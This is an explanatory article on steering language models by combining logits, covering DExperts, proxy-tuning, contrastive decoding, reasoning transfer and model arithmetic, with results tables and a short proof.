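The prompts are grouped by how GPT-2 Large continued them without steering. Neutral prompts are those for which 12 or 13 of its 25 continuations were positive. Negative prompts led to no positive continuations, and positive prompts led to 24 or 25. The table shows the percentage of continuations that had the target sentiment, according to an automatic classifier. "Opposing prompts" are those with the opposite sentiment to the target.

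| Target | Method | Neutral prompts (%) | Opposing prompts (%) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | GPT-2, unsteered | 50 | 0 | 29.28 |
| Positive | GeDi | 86 | 27 | 58.41 |
| Positive | Positive expert alone | 80 | 44 | 64.32 |
| Positive | DExperts, anti-expert only | 61 | 4 | 46.00 |
| Positive | DExperts, large | 94 | 36 | 45.83 |
| Negative | GPT-2, unsteered | 50 | 1 | 29.28 |
| Negative | GeDi | 91 | 60 | 84.11 |
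| Negative | Negative expert alone | 76 | 38 | 65.11 |
| Negative | DExperts, anti-expert only | 66 | 6 | 44.23 |
| Negative | DExperts, large | 96 | 64 | 45.91 |

DExperts almost always succeeded when the prompt was neutral. When the prompt was negative, it produced positive text only about 36 percent of the time. The positive expert alone did better on these prompts, at 44 percent, but it tended to treat whatever the prompt described as a film. The truncation step may explain part of the difference, since it prevents DExperts, but not the positive expert alone, from using words to which GPT-2 assigns a low probability after a negative opening.

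Turning positive prompts negative was much easier and worked 64 percent of the time. Liu and colleagues suggest that this is because almost any positive opening can take a negative turn. Human raters preferred DExperts to unsteered GPT-2 and three other methods in 62 to 78 percent of these comparisons. GeDi came close on sentiment but got worse ratings for fluency and staying on topic.

Using only an anti-expert worked far less well for sentiment than for toxicity. Detoxification only requires avoiding toxic text, but text that avoids sounding negative may still be neutral rather than positive. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the weakness, because the anti-expert-only version ran at a strength of 2.0 instead of 3.2.

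Liu and colleagues also tried rewriting existing sentences. They replaced the base model with BART, a model trained to reconstruct its input, and kept the sentiment experts. With α = 2.0, "Great food but horrible staff and very very rude workers!" became "A very nice restaurant", which lost the complaint along with the negative tone. The experts received only the rewritten text so far, not the original sentence, so their logits could not help preserve its meaning. Liu and colleagues present these results as a first exploration that needs more work.

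### How far can the strength go?

Liu and colleagues chose the strength α for sentiment by running 1,000 neutral prompts with values from −3.4 to 3.4 and plotting positivity against perplexity. Moving α away from zero in either direction smoothly strengthened the sentiment and raised the perplexity, so someone who wanted a friendly chatbot could pick a lower value than someone writing aggressive advertising.

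The curve flattened towards the ends, where each further loss of fluency shifted sentiment less, so the researchers chose an α of 3.2. Some flattening is inevitable when 94 percent of the texts are already positive. The toxicity curve, for α from 1.0 to 2.2, was also smooth.

These curves stop before the point where steering might break down. Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2023) found in *Air-Decoding* that fluency can fall rapidly once the steering strength passes a critical value, an effect they call attribute collapse. They demonstrated it with a classification formula like GeDi's, but the cause they identify could also affect DExperts. Models trained on a particular sentiment favour words that express it, and this preference is much stronger than any they have for or against ordinary words.

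In one example, the text so far is "The painting". A positive model gives "good" a probability of 0.10 and "of" 0.03, while a negative model gives them 0.01 and 0.05. With α = 3.2, the DExperts formula would multiply the odds of "good" against "of" by about 8,000. Unless the truncation step had already removed "good", the text would probably continue "The painting good".

Zhong and colleagues avoid the collapse by first compressing the probabilities. They replace each probability p with −1/ln p, so that 0.10 and 0.01 become 0.43 and 0.22. This reduces the positive model's ratio in favour of "good" from 10 to 2. With this change, perplexity stayed within a stable range as the strength increased.

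### Is adding logits better than classifying?

Liu and colleagues conclude that combining the models' probabilities directly steers better than using them to estimate the probability of a class, as GeDi does. However, they ran both systems themselves, and the systems differed in more than how they used the probabilities.

Model size can't explain the result, because DExperts beat GeDi on toxicity even with the small pair. The choice of steering strength probably can't either. DExperts did have an advantage, because the researchers tuned its α by looking at the trade-off while running GeDi at its recommended setting. But GeDi was worse on both toxicity and perplexity, and changing its strength would normally improve one at the expense of the other.

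The training data are a more serious concern for sentiment. The classifier that graded the texts was trained on the same film reviews as the expert and anti-expert, while GeDi's guide was trained on a different collection. When Liu and colleagues retrained the guide on the shared reviews, GeDi's scores fell by 1 to 2 percent. The difference in data is therefore unlikely to explain the sentiment results, but they report no such check for toxicity.

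GeDi also ran with its usual repetition penalty, which DExperts didn't have. Sampled text is less repetitive than greedy text, so it needs the penalty less, and penalising common words such as "the" and "of" can make the text stranger. GeDi's detoxified text had the highest share of distinct words of all the methods. Some of its high perplexity may come from the penalty rather than from classification.

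Finally, *GeDi* trains its guide partly as a classifier, whereas the expert and anti-expert in *DExperts* have only ordinary language-model training. Isolating the effect of the formula would require testing both formulas with the same pair of guides and the same sampling settings, which Liu and colleagues did not do.

In a more independent comparison, Zhong and colleagues ran the public code for both methods on GPT-2 Medium, with 15 prompts and 100 continuations per prompt, half for each sentiment. They graded the results with a classifier trained on Yelp reviews. GeDi produced the wanted sentiment 94.23 percent of the time and DExperts 94.74 percent, so the difference in control almost disappeared. The texts were 50 tokens long, which suggests that GeDi's fading guidance did little harm at that length.

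GeDi was still less fluent than DExperts. Its perplexity was 169.86, against 51.99 for DExperts, and human raters gave it 2.60 out of 5 for fluency, against 3.02. Since the raters also found GeDi less fluent, the gap is probably not just a quirk of perplexity. The repetition penalty may have contributed again, if Zhong and colleagues kept GeDi's default settings. Their toxicity results are less useful for this question because they copied GeDi's score from another paper.

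The toxicity ranking has at least held up when the grader changed. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, rescored the published texts with a newer version of the Perspective API. The scores fell sharply, but most of the older methods kept their relative positions. When Deng and Raffel also rescored the texts, the chance of a toxic continuation was 0.055 for GeDi and 0.021 for DExperts. Both checks used existing texts, so they don't show whether GeDi had suitable settings when it produced them.

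Deng and Raffel's own method, RAD, is evidence that classification is not always inferior. It trains a small model to score how well an unfinished text fits the attribute, and adds a multiple of that score to the logits of the base model's most likely tokens. At one setting, RAD turned 52 percent of negative prompts positive with a perplexity of 25.02, compared with 36 percent and 45.83 for DExperts. (Deng and Raffel's table lists 25.83 for DExperts, apparently a copying error.) The two methods sampled from different sets of candidate tokens, which affects perplexity. RAD's scoring model was also trained on millions of reviews, compared with fewer than 5,000 for each of the DExperts models, so the amount of data may explain much of RAD's lead.

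## Can a small tuned model stand in for tuning a large one?

DExperts changes one attribute of a large model's text. Proxy-tuning uses the same formula to transfer whatever a small model has learned in tuning, such as how to follow instructions or solve a certain kind of problem. It needs two versions of the small model, one from before tuning and one from after, and adds the difference between their logits to those of a large untuned model:

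P(x) = softmax(z_large + z_tuned − z_untuned)

*Tuning Language Models by Proxy* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2024) proposes steering a large model with a small tuned one when the large model costs too much to tune or its developers keep the parameters private. The small tuned model is the expert, the same model before tuning is the anti-expert, and the steering strength is 1. Unlike the anti-experts in DExperts, this one was not trained on bad examples. Subtracting its logits from the expert's leaves the change that tuning made to the small model. The method works to the extent that tuning would have changed the large model's logits in the same way.

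A few months earlier, Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023) had derived the same formula in *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models* and called it emulated fine-tuning. One of their example questions is where the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born (Paris). The table shows invented probabilities for the first word of the reply.

| Next token | Large, untuned | Small, untuned | Small, tuned | Small tuned ÷ small untuned | Result |
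|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 2.25 | 0.79 |
| Beijing | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 2.50 | 0.15 |
| 1955 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.06 |

The large model gives Paris, the right answer, a higher probability than the wrong city, but it gives most of the probability to a year because it hasn't been trained to answer the question asked. The small tuned model gives nearly all the probability to cities, but slightly more to the wrong one than to Paris. Multiplying the large model's probabilities by the ratio and rescaling makes Paris clearly the most probable answer, although neither model ranked it first.

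### Contrastive decoding

The same three sets of logits can go in a different order:

z_tuned + (z_large − z_untuned)

In this form, the formula steers the small tuned model with the difference in logits between a large and a small untuned model. In the example, "Paris" is 1.5 times as probable under the large untuned model as under the small one, and "Beijing" is only a quarter as probable, so adding the difference corrects the small tuned model's geographical error.

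Li and colleagues used the difference in brackets as the score for choosing tokens in contrastive decoding, which involves no tuned model. They reasoned that small models repeat themselves and drift off topic more than large ones do, so a token is probably a good choice if the large model gives it a much higher probability than the small one does. One of their pairs was OPT-13B and OPT-125M, which is about 100 times smaller. On average across their tests, human raters judged text from contrastive decoding more coherent than text from nucleus sampling 2.6 times as often as the reverse. A bigger difference in size helped up to a point. Using a simple model that counts short word sequences as the small model made the text worse, because such models make too many errors that the large model would never make.

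The cutoff at a tenth of the top token's probability keeps out absurd tokens such as "NetMessage", but it becomes looser when the large model is unsure. If the top token has a probability of only 0.1, every token with at least 0.01 stays in.

Proxy-tuning needs such a rule less because it also multiplies by the small tuned model's probability, which is normally tiny for an absurd token. Mitchell and colleagues tried a milder rule, applying the large-to-small ratio only to the small tuned model's most probable tokens, up to a chosen total probability. With a total of 0.95, factual errors per prompt fell from 0.300 to 0.289, but with 0.9 they rose to 0.352. Helpfulness barely changed, so the case for filtering here is weak.

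Leaving out the filter also has the advantage of keeping unlikely tokens available. When Liu and colleagues transferred the style of a set of mathematics solutions, more than 99.7 percent of the steered answers gave the final result after four hash signs, as the training examples did. A large untuned model would rarely write these signs, so DExperts, which first discards the large model's unlikely tokens, might never have been able to select them.

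### Separating knowledge from behaviour

The derivation of emulated fine-tuning starts from an identity that holds for any tuned model:

P_tuned(x) = P_untuned(x) × [P_tuned(x) / P_untuned(x)]

Mitchell and colleagues treat the first factor as what the model learned in pre-training (training on general text) and the ratio as what it learned in tuning. They also interpret the logarithm of the ratio as a reward. The two factors can come from models of different sizes. Proxy-tuning, which they call up-scaling, takes the first factor from a large model and the ratio from small ones. Down-scaling takes the first factor from a small model and the ratio from large ones. It has little practical use, since anyone who has the large tuned model can run it directly, but comparing it with up-scaling shows which abilities depend on model size in pre-training and which depend on model size in tuning.

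The researchers ran the comparison on the Llama 1, Llama 2 and Falcon families, using everyday requests and questions people had posted on Reddit. GPT-4 graded the answers. More pre-training mostly made the answers more accurate, while tuning at a larger scale mostly made them more helpful. On average, up-scaling achieved nearly 70 percent of the gain in factual accuracy from the small tuned model to the large tuned one. In a separate check of 100 answers, GPT-4 agreed with human annotators only 61 percent of the time on whether an answer contained an error, but the researchers examined 30 of the disagreements and sided with GPT-4 in 77 percent of them.

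Most tokens barely change when the large model is added, so generation can be sped up. The small tuned model writes several tokens in a row, and the other two models check the whole block in one pass. The program keeps the tokens up to the first one that the full combination would have chosen differently. For a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model combined with the 70-billion-parameter base model, this raised the speed on the Reddit questions from 6.1 to 15.1 tokens per second without changing the output. The large tuned model alone, without any such speed-up, generated 9.3 tokens per second.

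### How much of the gap closes?

In their main experiment, Liu and colleagues steered the untuned 13B and 70B Llama 2 models, using the 7-billion-parameter (7B) chat model as the expert and its untuned version as the anti-expert. The table gives the results for 70B. The last column shows the improvement from proxy-tuning as a share of the improvement from tuning the large model directly.

| Test | 7B tuned | 70B untuned | 70B proxy-tuned | 70B directly tuned | Gap closed (%) |
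|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended instructions (win rate, %) | 82.5 | 3.7 | 88.0 | 90.4 | 97 |
| Grade-school mathematics (% correct) | 23.0 | 9.6 | 32.0 | 51.8 | 53 |
| Toxic continuations (%, lower is better) | 0.0 | 67.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 100 |
| Misleading questions, multiple choice (% correct) | 55.9 | 42.3 | 59.2 | 68.3 | 65 |
| Misleading questions, open answers (% true and informative) | 81.3 | 53.9 | 85.1 | 79.6 | 121 |

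Liu and colleagues report that proxy-tuning closed 88 percent of the gap on average. (The rounded scores in the table give 87.) The figure is impressive, but it overstates how well the method works because the untuned model starts so low. That model scores 3.7 percent on instructions mainly because it doesn't treat them as instructions. By the same measure, the 7B chat model alone would close 76 percent of the gap.

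Adding the large model to the small tuned one through proxy-tuning closed 70 percent of the performance gap between the 7B and 70B chat models on instructions. It closed only 31 percent on mathematics and 27 percent on the multiple-choice questions.

Proxy-tuning clearly beat direct tuning in only one case, the open-ended answers to TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. The proxy-tuned 70B model gave true answers 92.3 percent of the time, against 85.8 percent for the directly tuned one, and was informative almost as often (92.8 against 93.8 percent). Liu and colleagues suggest that changing a model's parameters may damage some of its knowledge, which steering leaves intact. The multiple-choice results don't fit that explanation well, since direct tuning won there by 9 points. The 7B chat model also beat the 70B chat model on the open-ended answers, so some of the proxy-tuned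 model's lead may come from the small model's way of answering, including its greater caution, and not only from better-preserved knowledge.

### Which skills transfer?

Liu and colleagues also tried experts with narrower training. For trivia and mathematics, they tuned Llama 2 models of all three sizes on examples of each task. For programming, they used Code Llama, a version of Llama 2 with extensive further training on code.

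| Task | 7B tuned | 13B proxy-tuned | 13B directly tuned | 70B proxy-tuned | 70B directly tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia questions | 55.8 | 55.9 | 59.5 | 62.7 | 63.1 |
| Grade-school mathematics | 40.6 | 43.9 | 51.0 | 53.9 | 67.9 |
| Writing Python functions | 68.9 | 65.7 | 78.6 | 70.7 | 89.2 |
| Python problems from Stack Overflow | 53.6 | 42.8 | 56.9 | 50.6 | 67.6 |

(The programming scores are the percentage of problems for which at least one of ten attempts worked.)

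On trivia, the 70B model steered by a tuned 7B model scored within half a point of the directly tuned 70B model. The large model already contained the facts, and tuning mostly had to teach it to state them in the expected form. On mathematics, proxy-tuning scored about halfway between the small tuned model and the large tuned one. On code, the small tuned model alone outscored the 13B model it steered, and on the Stack Overflow problems it also outscored the steered 70B model.

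The rearranged formula helps explain the code results, because it shows that steering adds the difference between a large and a small general model to the small code model. Liu and colleagues suspect that this difference adds little once a model has specialised. So proxy-tuning works best when the large model already has the ability and only needs to respond differently. It works less well when direct tuning would build a new skill, since a larger model can learn more from the same training than the small pair can transfer to it.

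Changes in the probabilities of individual tokens support the same conclusion. For each token the proxy-tuned 13B model chose, Liu and colleagues compared its probability under that model and under the untuned one. In equations within the mathematics answers, steering raised the probability by an average of 0.131 for tokens to the left of the equals sign, where the model sets up the calculation, but by only 0.056 for those to the right. Part of the difference may arise because a result like the 9 in "13 − 4 = 9" is easy to predict, so its probability has little room to rise. On TruthfulQA, the words that gained most belonged to phrases like "There is no scientific", "is a common myth" and "I cannot provide", which mostly change the style of an answer or challenge the question.

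The researchers then varied the steering strength from 0.2 to 2.0 on the same test. The share of true answers kept rising with the strength, while the share of informative ones peaked at 0.4. Stronger steering probably makes the model decline to answer more often, which raises the share of true answers because a refusal makes no false claims. Users can therefore adjust the strength gradually to get more informative or more cautious answers.

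### Training the small model for its role

Ordinary proxy-tuning trains the small model alone and combines it with the large one only during text generation. The small model may therefore learn things the large model can already do, or changes that don't suit the large model. Consistent proxy tuning, a 2024 method, uses the combination during training as well. It adds the large model's logits to the small model's, subtracts those of an untuned copy of the small model, and adjusts the small model until the combination gives the right answers.

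This requires the large model's logits for the training examples, which can be expensive when they come from a paid service. *Advanced Black-Box Tuning of Large Language Models with Limited API Calls* (Xie, Wan and colleagues, 2025) cuts the cost by querying the large model on about 1 percent of the examples, chosen to differ from one another. A statistical model estimates the logits for the rest, along with the uncertainty of each estimate. When the uncertainty is too high, the program queries the large model instead. This method raised average accuracy from 55.92 percent for the untuned models to 86.85 percent. Xie and colleagues report that it is at least as accurate as consistent proxy tuning, with 1.38 percent of the queries.

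### Reasoning models

Reasoning models write out long chains of steps and often go back to check or correct them. Training a large model to do this is expensive, so guiding it with a small tuned model instead is attractive. Reasoning is also a harder test of steering than tone or format, because the behaviour has to last for thousands of tokens.

*Logit Arithmetic Elicits Long Reasoning Capabilities Without Training* (Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues, 2025) uses a 1.5B reasoning model to steer Qwen2.5-32B, which doesn't reason at length. Over six tests of mathematics, science and programming, the large model averaged 35.0 percent alone, the small one 33.1, and the two together 42.5. A 32B model trained directly on 800,000 reasoning examples averaged 60.2, so steering closed about 30 percent of the gap. When the comparison was a 32B model trained on 1,000 examples, steering closed 45 percent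 of that gap.

The steered model began to write words such as "Wait" and revise earlier steps, which the large model rarely did alone. Length alone did not explain the improvement. When the researchers forced the large model to continue by inserting "Wait" where it would have stopped, it often repeated the same conclusion. But the steered model also invented contradictions in some answers and failed to recover from wrong assumptions in others. Running the three models one after another slowed generation from 10.1 to 7.6 tokens per second.

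Zhang and colleagues also trained the small model to complement the large one. They gave it pairs of answers in which one model was right and the other wrong, and rewarded it for preferring the correct answer. The average rose slightly, to 43.5 percent. The pairs were all answers to mathematics problems, and programming scores fell a little compared with ordinary steering.

A larger guide helps more. *RAST* (Ouyang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) used small models trained by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions and training favours the successful ones. On a set of 500 competition problems, Qwen2.5-32B scored 68.6 percent untuned and 81.3 percent after direct training. Steering it with a pair of 7B models raised its score to 79.0 percent, and a 14B pair raised it to 80.7 percent, closing 95 percent of the gap between the untuned and directly trained versions. But the trained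 14B model scored 78.2 percent on its own, so adding the 32B model gained only 2.5 points. On the much harder AIME 2024 competition, the trained 14B model scored 14.4 percent alone and 18.3 percent when it steered the 32B model, far below the 27.6 percent from direct training.

Ouyang and colleagues offer an explanation for why the transfer works. They took solutions written by models trained with reinforcement learning and had the corresponding untuned models predict the next token at each point. The untuned model's top choice matched the token in the solution more than 95 percent of the time. Many of the differences came at tokens that begin a check, a correction or a new approach, so a guide needs to intervene only occasionally. However, a single different token can change the rest of a solution, so a 95 percent match does not mean that the untuned model was close to solving the problem.

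The approach also extends to models that take images. *ProxyThinker* (2025) applies the difference between a small visual reasoning model and an ordinary one to larger models, and reports gains on spatial and mathematical problems. The large models in the language tests are mostly from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families. Many newer models already reason at length, and these results don't show how much a small guide could add to the best of them.

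### Access to the scores

Every method that combines logits needs the large model's scores for possible next tokens. Anyone with a copy of the model can compute them, but a commercial service may return only the finished text or a few of the highest scores. DExperts had the top 100 scores for GPT-3 Ada, while Liu and colleagues could get only the top five for GPT-3.5. The GPT-3.5 service also could not continue a partly written reply, so they could steer only a single token.

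Liu and colleagues therefore used multiple-choice questions about recent news, where the reply is a single letter from A to D. GPT-3.5's training data reportedly ended in September 2021. To make an expert on later events, they trained Llama 2 7B on news articles, and they used the original model as the anti-expert. Steering raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 54.2 to 56.5 percent, although the expert alone reached only 37.2 percent. A weak model can therefore improve a stronger one if the difference between its two versions carries new information. The test favored the method, because the researchers found the articles by searching for the test questions. An expert trained on general recent news might have helped less.

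Some services let users adjust a model's scores without revealing those scores. Zhang and colleagues point to a setting in OpenAI's interface, called logit_bias, that makes chosen tokens more or less likely. In principle, a program could calculate the difference between the two small models' scores and send it as a bias, without access to the large model's scores. But the difference changes with every token, so each token would need its own request, and the service would have to continue unfinished text.

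### Different vocabularies

The three models must also share a vocabulary, so in practice they usually come from one family. One way around this is to match each token in one vocabulary to the most similarly spelled token in the other. Zhang and colleagues matched the tokens once in advance, then used their Qwen guide on large models from three other families. All three large models improved on competition mathematics, one of them by 25.9 percentage points. The matching is only approximate because a word that is one token in one vocabulary may be three in another.

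*Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (Hayase, Liu and colleagues, 2026) avoids the need to match tokens by having every model predict the next byte instead of the next token. Computers store text as bytes, and an ordinary English letter takes up one byte. A byte has 256 possible values, so the models all share the same 256 options.

The conversion adds up the probabilities of all the tokens that agree with the text so far. Suppose the text is "the c" and the only tokens that could complete it are " cat", with a probability of 0.03, and " car" and " cup", with 0.01 each. The next letter is then "a" with probability 0.04/0.05 = 0.8 and "u" with probability 0.2. Another model may split the same words into different tokens, but the conversion still produces a probability for "a".

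The difficulty is that a long text can be split into tokens in an enormous number of ways. Most of these never occur in training, because the program that splits the text always splits a given text the same way. For example, one model's vocabulary has a token for " world", so the split " wor" followed by "ld" never appeared in its training data. Hayase and colleagues discard such impossible splits. This leaves only the last few characters ambiguous, so the number of options to check stays small however long the text is. In a test on English, the converted model predicted text almost as well as the original, at 0.87 bits per character against 0.85 (lower is better).

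With this method, they steered Llama 3.1 8B using a 1B model from a different family, OLMo 2, in its tuned and untuned versions.

| Test | Llama 3.1 8B, untuned | OLMo 2 1B, tuned | Llama 3.1 8B, proxy-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions (win rate, %) | 0.88 | 33.5 | 33.5 |
| Grade-school mathematics (% correct) | 55.3 | 51.9 | 76.6 |
| General knowledge, multiple choice (% correct) | 27.8 | 35.2 | 59.5 |

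The combination scored more than 20 points higher than the better of its two models on mathematics and knowledge. On instructions, it only equalled the small tuned model, although Hayase and colleagues write that the combination consistently outperformed that model. The comparison doesn't include a directly tuned Llama 3.1 8B, so it can't show how close the combination comes to one.

Generating text byte by byte is also slower. English text in their tests averaged about 4.5 characters per token, so the models have to make four or five predictions instead of one.

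## How are several attributes combined in one formula?

DExperts and proxy-tuning each combine exactly three sets of logits. Someone who wants text that is simple, cheerful and free of insults needs more terms than that. Dekoninck and colleagues devised a general notation for such combinations, called model arithmetic. A formula such as

M + 0.5 M_formal − 0.3 M_angry

means that the program multiplies each model's log-probabilities by the coefficient in front of it, adds them up, divides by the sum of the coefficients (here 1.2) and applies the softmax.

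M_formal can be a separate model, but in most of the paper's examples it is the same chat model with a different instruction, such as one asking for formal and objective language. Adding an attribute this way requires writing a sentence of English instead of training a model. The notation also covers older methods. DExperts, for example, is written as M + λ(M⁺ − M⁻), where λ is the steering strength.

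### What the result minimises

Chan and colleagues showed that a product of models minimises a weighted sum of KL divergences to them. Dekoninck and colleagues prove a more general version, in which the weights can be negative and can differ from token to token.

The proof is short when the weights are constant. Let the inputs be distributions Qᵢ with weights λᵢ that add up to S. We want the distribution P that minimises

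Σᵢ λᵢ KL(P‖Qᵢ) = Σₓ P(x) [S log P(x) − Σᵢ λᵢ log Qᵢ(x)]

Let P* be the output of model arithmetic, which is exp((1/S) Σᵢ λᵢ log Qᵢ(x)) divided by its total, Z. Then Σᵢ λᵢ log Qᵢ(x) equals S log P*(x) + S log Z, and substituting this gives

Σᵢ λᵢ KL(P‖Qᵢ) = S × KL(P‖P*) − S log Z

The last term doesn't depend on P. KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so if S is positive, the minimum is at P = P*. If S were negative, P* would be the maximum, which is why the coefficients in a formula must have a positive sum.

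A term with a negative weight, such as −0.6 KL(P‖Q), lowers the total as P moves away from Q. Minimizing the total therefore pushes P away from Q, while the positive terms keep P close to the other inputs.

### A fairy tale in four formulas

In the paper's opening example, the task is to write a one-sentence fairy tale. The formula combines a model told that it is a child, one told that it is an adult, one that always talks about magic, and a classifier for formal language. Each row of the table adds a term to the formula in the row above.

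| Formula | Coefficients after dividing by their sum | Subject of the tale |
|---|---|---|
| M_child | child 1 | A princess rides a unicorn and outwits a dragon |
| − 0.6 M_adult | child 2.5, adult −1.5 | A rainbow unicorn poops ice cream |
| + C_formal | child 2.5, adult −1.5, formality 2.5 | A baby unicorn has a beautiful mane |
| + 2 union(M_child, M_magic) | child 0.42, adult −0.25, formality 0.42, union 0.83 | A princess makes ice cream appear out of thin air |

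The first tale is suitable for children but doesn't sound as if a child wrote it. Subtracting the adult model fixes that. The 0.6 has a larger effect than it seems to because the coefficients sum to only 0.4, and dividing by that sum turns them into 2.5 and −1.5. This equals DExperts with the child model as both base model and expert, the adult model as anti-expert, and a steering strength of 1.5. In general, subtracting λ times a model gives a strength of λ/(1 − λ), which rises steeply as λ approaches 1.

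The last row shows a side effect of the same division. Adding the union term raises the sum from 0.4 to 2.4, so every earlier term becomes six times weaker, even though its coefficient, such as the −0.6 on M_adult, stays the same. Preserving the effect of the earlier terms requires increasing their coefficients as well.

### The union operator

A weighted sum of log-probabilities favours tokens that have a reasonable probability under every model. A writer combining a child's voice with talk of magic may instead want words typical of either one. The union operator takes the larger of the two probabilities for each token and rescales the results. The intersection operator takes the smaller. The table applies both operators to the three-token example from the first section.

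| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.80 | 0.19 | 0.01 |
| Model B | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.80 |
| Equal-weight product | 0.24 | 0.52 | 0.24 |
| Union | 0.45 | 0.11 | 0.45 |
| Intersection | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.05 |

The union keeps each model's most probable token and gives the compromise token even less probability than an average would (0.19). In the theorem, the union corresponds to weights that vary by token. A gets all the weight on tokens where its probability is higher, and B gets all the weight on the rest.

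Dekoninck and colleagues compare addition with the union by asking what a UFO is. Adding a "human" and an "alien" version of a chat model produced a mostly human answer. The union produced an answer in which the speaker greets a "fellow human" and then mentions its fellow beings from "Earth-2294387523498".

The operator is more useful for subtraction. Subtracting a model instructed to be toxic penalises toxic words, but it also promotes any word that is rare in toxic text. The formula M − λ union(M_toxic, M) avoids this. If a token is more probable under M than under M_toxic, the union equals M, and the subtraction leaves the token's score unchanged relative to other such tokens. Only tokens that the toxic instruction makes more likely lose probability.

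The next table uses invented probabilities for the word after "The committee is full of".

| Next token | M | M_toxic | M − 0.6 M_toxic | M − 0.96 union(M_toxic, M) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| idiots | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| people | 0.89 | 0.5996 | 0.56 | 0.99 |
| pangolins | 0.01 | 0.0004 | 0.44 | 0.01 |

Both formulas remove "idiots", but plain subtraction also raises "pangolins" from 1 to 44 percent. The union formula preserves the balance between the two harmless words, even though its strength is 24, compared with 1.5 for subtraction.

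### Adding a classifier

Some properties are easier to recognise than to request in an instruction. In one example, researchers subtracted a detector of machine-written text to make GPT-2's writing seem more human.

A classifier C gives a whole text a score between 0 and 1, so Dekoninck and colleagues run it on the text with each candidate token appended and add λ log C to that token's score. In the theorem, this adds one KL term with weight λ and subtracts another with the same weight, so the sum of the coefficients doesn't change.

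Running the classifier on the whole vocabulary would be too slow, so the program runs it only on the most likely candidates and gives all the others the classifier's score for the text so far. This makes a classifier poor at promoting a word that the language models consider unlikely.

### Reducing toxicity

For their main test, Dekoninck and colleagues took 2,000 toxic messages from /pol/, a political forum on 4chan, and had three models write replies of up to 32 tokens. The Perspective API scored the toxicity of each reply. The comparison methods included FUDGE, which adds a classifier, and PREADD, a 2023 method that subtracts the logits the same model produces under a toxic prompt.

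| Method | Llama 2 13B, toxicity | Perplexity | Pythia 12B, toxicity | Perplexity | MPT 7B, toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 0.288 | 13.46 | 0.264 | 22.90 | 0.269 | 19.77 |
| FUDGE (M + C) | 0.234 | 14.71 | 0.212 | 24.36 | 0.241 | 20.57 |
| PREADD (M − 0.6 M_toxic) | 0.208 | 12.73 | 0.183 | 32.38 | 0.190 | 23.07 |
| M − 0.96 union | 0.201 | 11.08 | 0.170 | 22.87 | 0.193 | 19.67 |
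| M − 0.96 union + 0.04 C | 0.172 | 11.40 | 0.148 | 23.93 | 0.174 | 20.33 |

The union formula reduces toxicity about as well as PREADD, though slightly less well on MPT. Its clearer advantage is lower perplexity. Adding the classifier reduces toxicity further on all three models. The classifier's coefficient is 0.04, and the other coefficients also sum to 0.04, so after division it has a weight of 1, as in FUDGE.

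The perplexity figures need some caution because the scoring model is the unsteered model itself. At a strength of 24, a token that is only 10 percent more probable under the toxic instruction becomes about ten times less likely. This may leave fewer likely tokens to choose from, which could explain why steered text from Llama 2 has a lower perplexity than unsteered text without being better written.

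Dekoninck and colleagues also had GPT-4 compare pairs of replies. It preferred the formula with union and classifier in 41 to 43 percent of cases and PREADD in 32 to 35 percent, with ties in the rest. Without the classifier, the result on Llama 2 was nearly even, with 40 percent for the formula and 38 percent for PREADD.

The pattern was similar when the task was to continue negative film reviews in a positive tone. On Llama 2, positivity was 0.398 for PREADD, 0.393 for the union formula and 0.466 with the classifier added. So most of the benefit comes from combining different kinds of term. The smallest GPT-2 model was a partial exception on toxicity, because FUDGE beat both formulas that relied on a toxic prompt alone. A model that small may not process the prompt well enough to provide a useful contrast.

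### Adjusting one attribute among several

To test finer control, the researchers used a Llama 2 chat model and two formulas with several attributes each. The first was

λ₁ M_happy + λ₂ M_simple + λ₃ union(M_helpful, M_sports) + (1 − λ₃) M_helpful

and the second controlled formality, educational content and simplicity. They changed one coefficient at a time, kept the others at 1, and generated answers to 1,000 everyday tasks. Automatic classifiers measured most attributes, and average word length measured simplicity.

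Each attribute increased smoothly with its own coefficient, mostly along a nearly straight line. Sport was the exception, rising substantially only once its coefficient, divided by the sum of the coefficients, passed 1.0. By then the coefficient of M_helpful was negative, so the formula steered away from ordinary answers as well as towards sporting ones. At high settings, sport became more prominent than the instruction alone could make it, with one answer praising chicken soup for having "the flavor of a slam dunk".

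The highest perplexity was 6.2, compared with 4.8 for the worst of the models steered by instructions alone. Quality dropped visibly only at the strongest setting for educational content, a coefficient of 12, where the text occasionally contained nonexistent words. That attribute came from a classifier, which doesn't measure fluency.

### Fewer model calls

A formula with four language-model terms needs four model runs per token. Speculative sampling, the draft-and-check approach that also sped up emulated fine-tuning, reduces the number of runs per token without changing the distribution of the text.

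Suppose the draft distribution is P₁ and the desired one is P₂. The program accepts a drafted token x with probability min(1, P₂(x)/P₁(x)). If it rejects the token, it draws a replacement from the positive part of P₂ − P₁, rescaled to sum to one, and discards everything drafted after the rejected token. Token x is therefore drafted and accepted with probability min(P₁(x), P₂(x)), and replacements add the remaining probability needed to reach P₂(x).

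Dekoninck and colleagues use part of the formula to draft tokens. For M + 0.5 M_formal, the program can write several tokens with M alone and then run M_formal once to check the whole block. The best block length depends on how often drafted tokens are accepted. If the two terms take equal compute and 90 percent of drafted tokens are accepted, the best length under the paper's compute formula is four tokens, which takes about 1.45 model runs per token instead of 2. Larger coefficients make the full formula differ more from the draft, so stronger steering saves less compute. Classifier terms can't be delayed this way and must be computed for every token.

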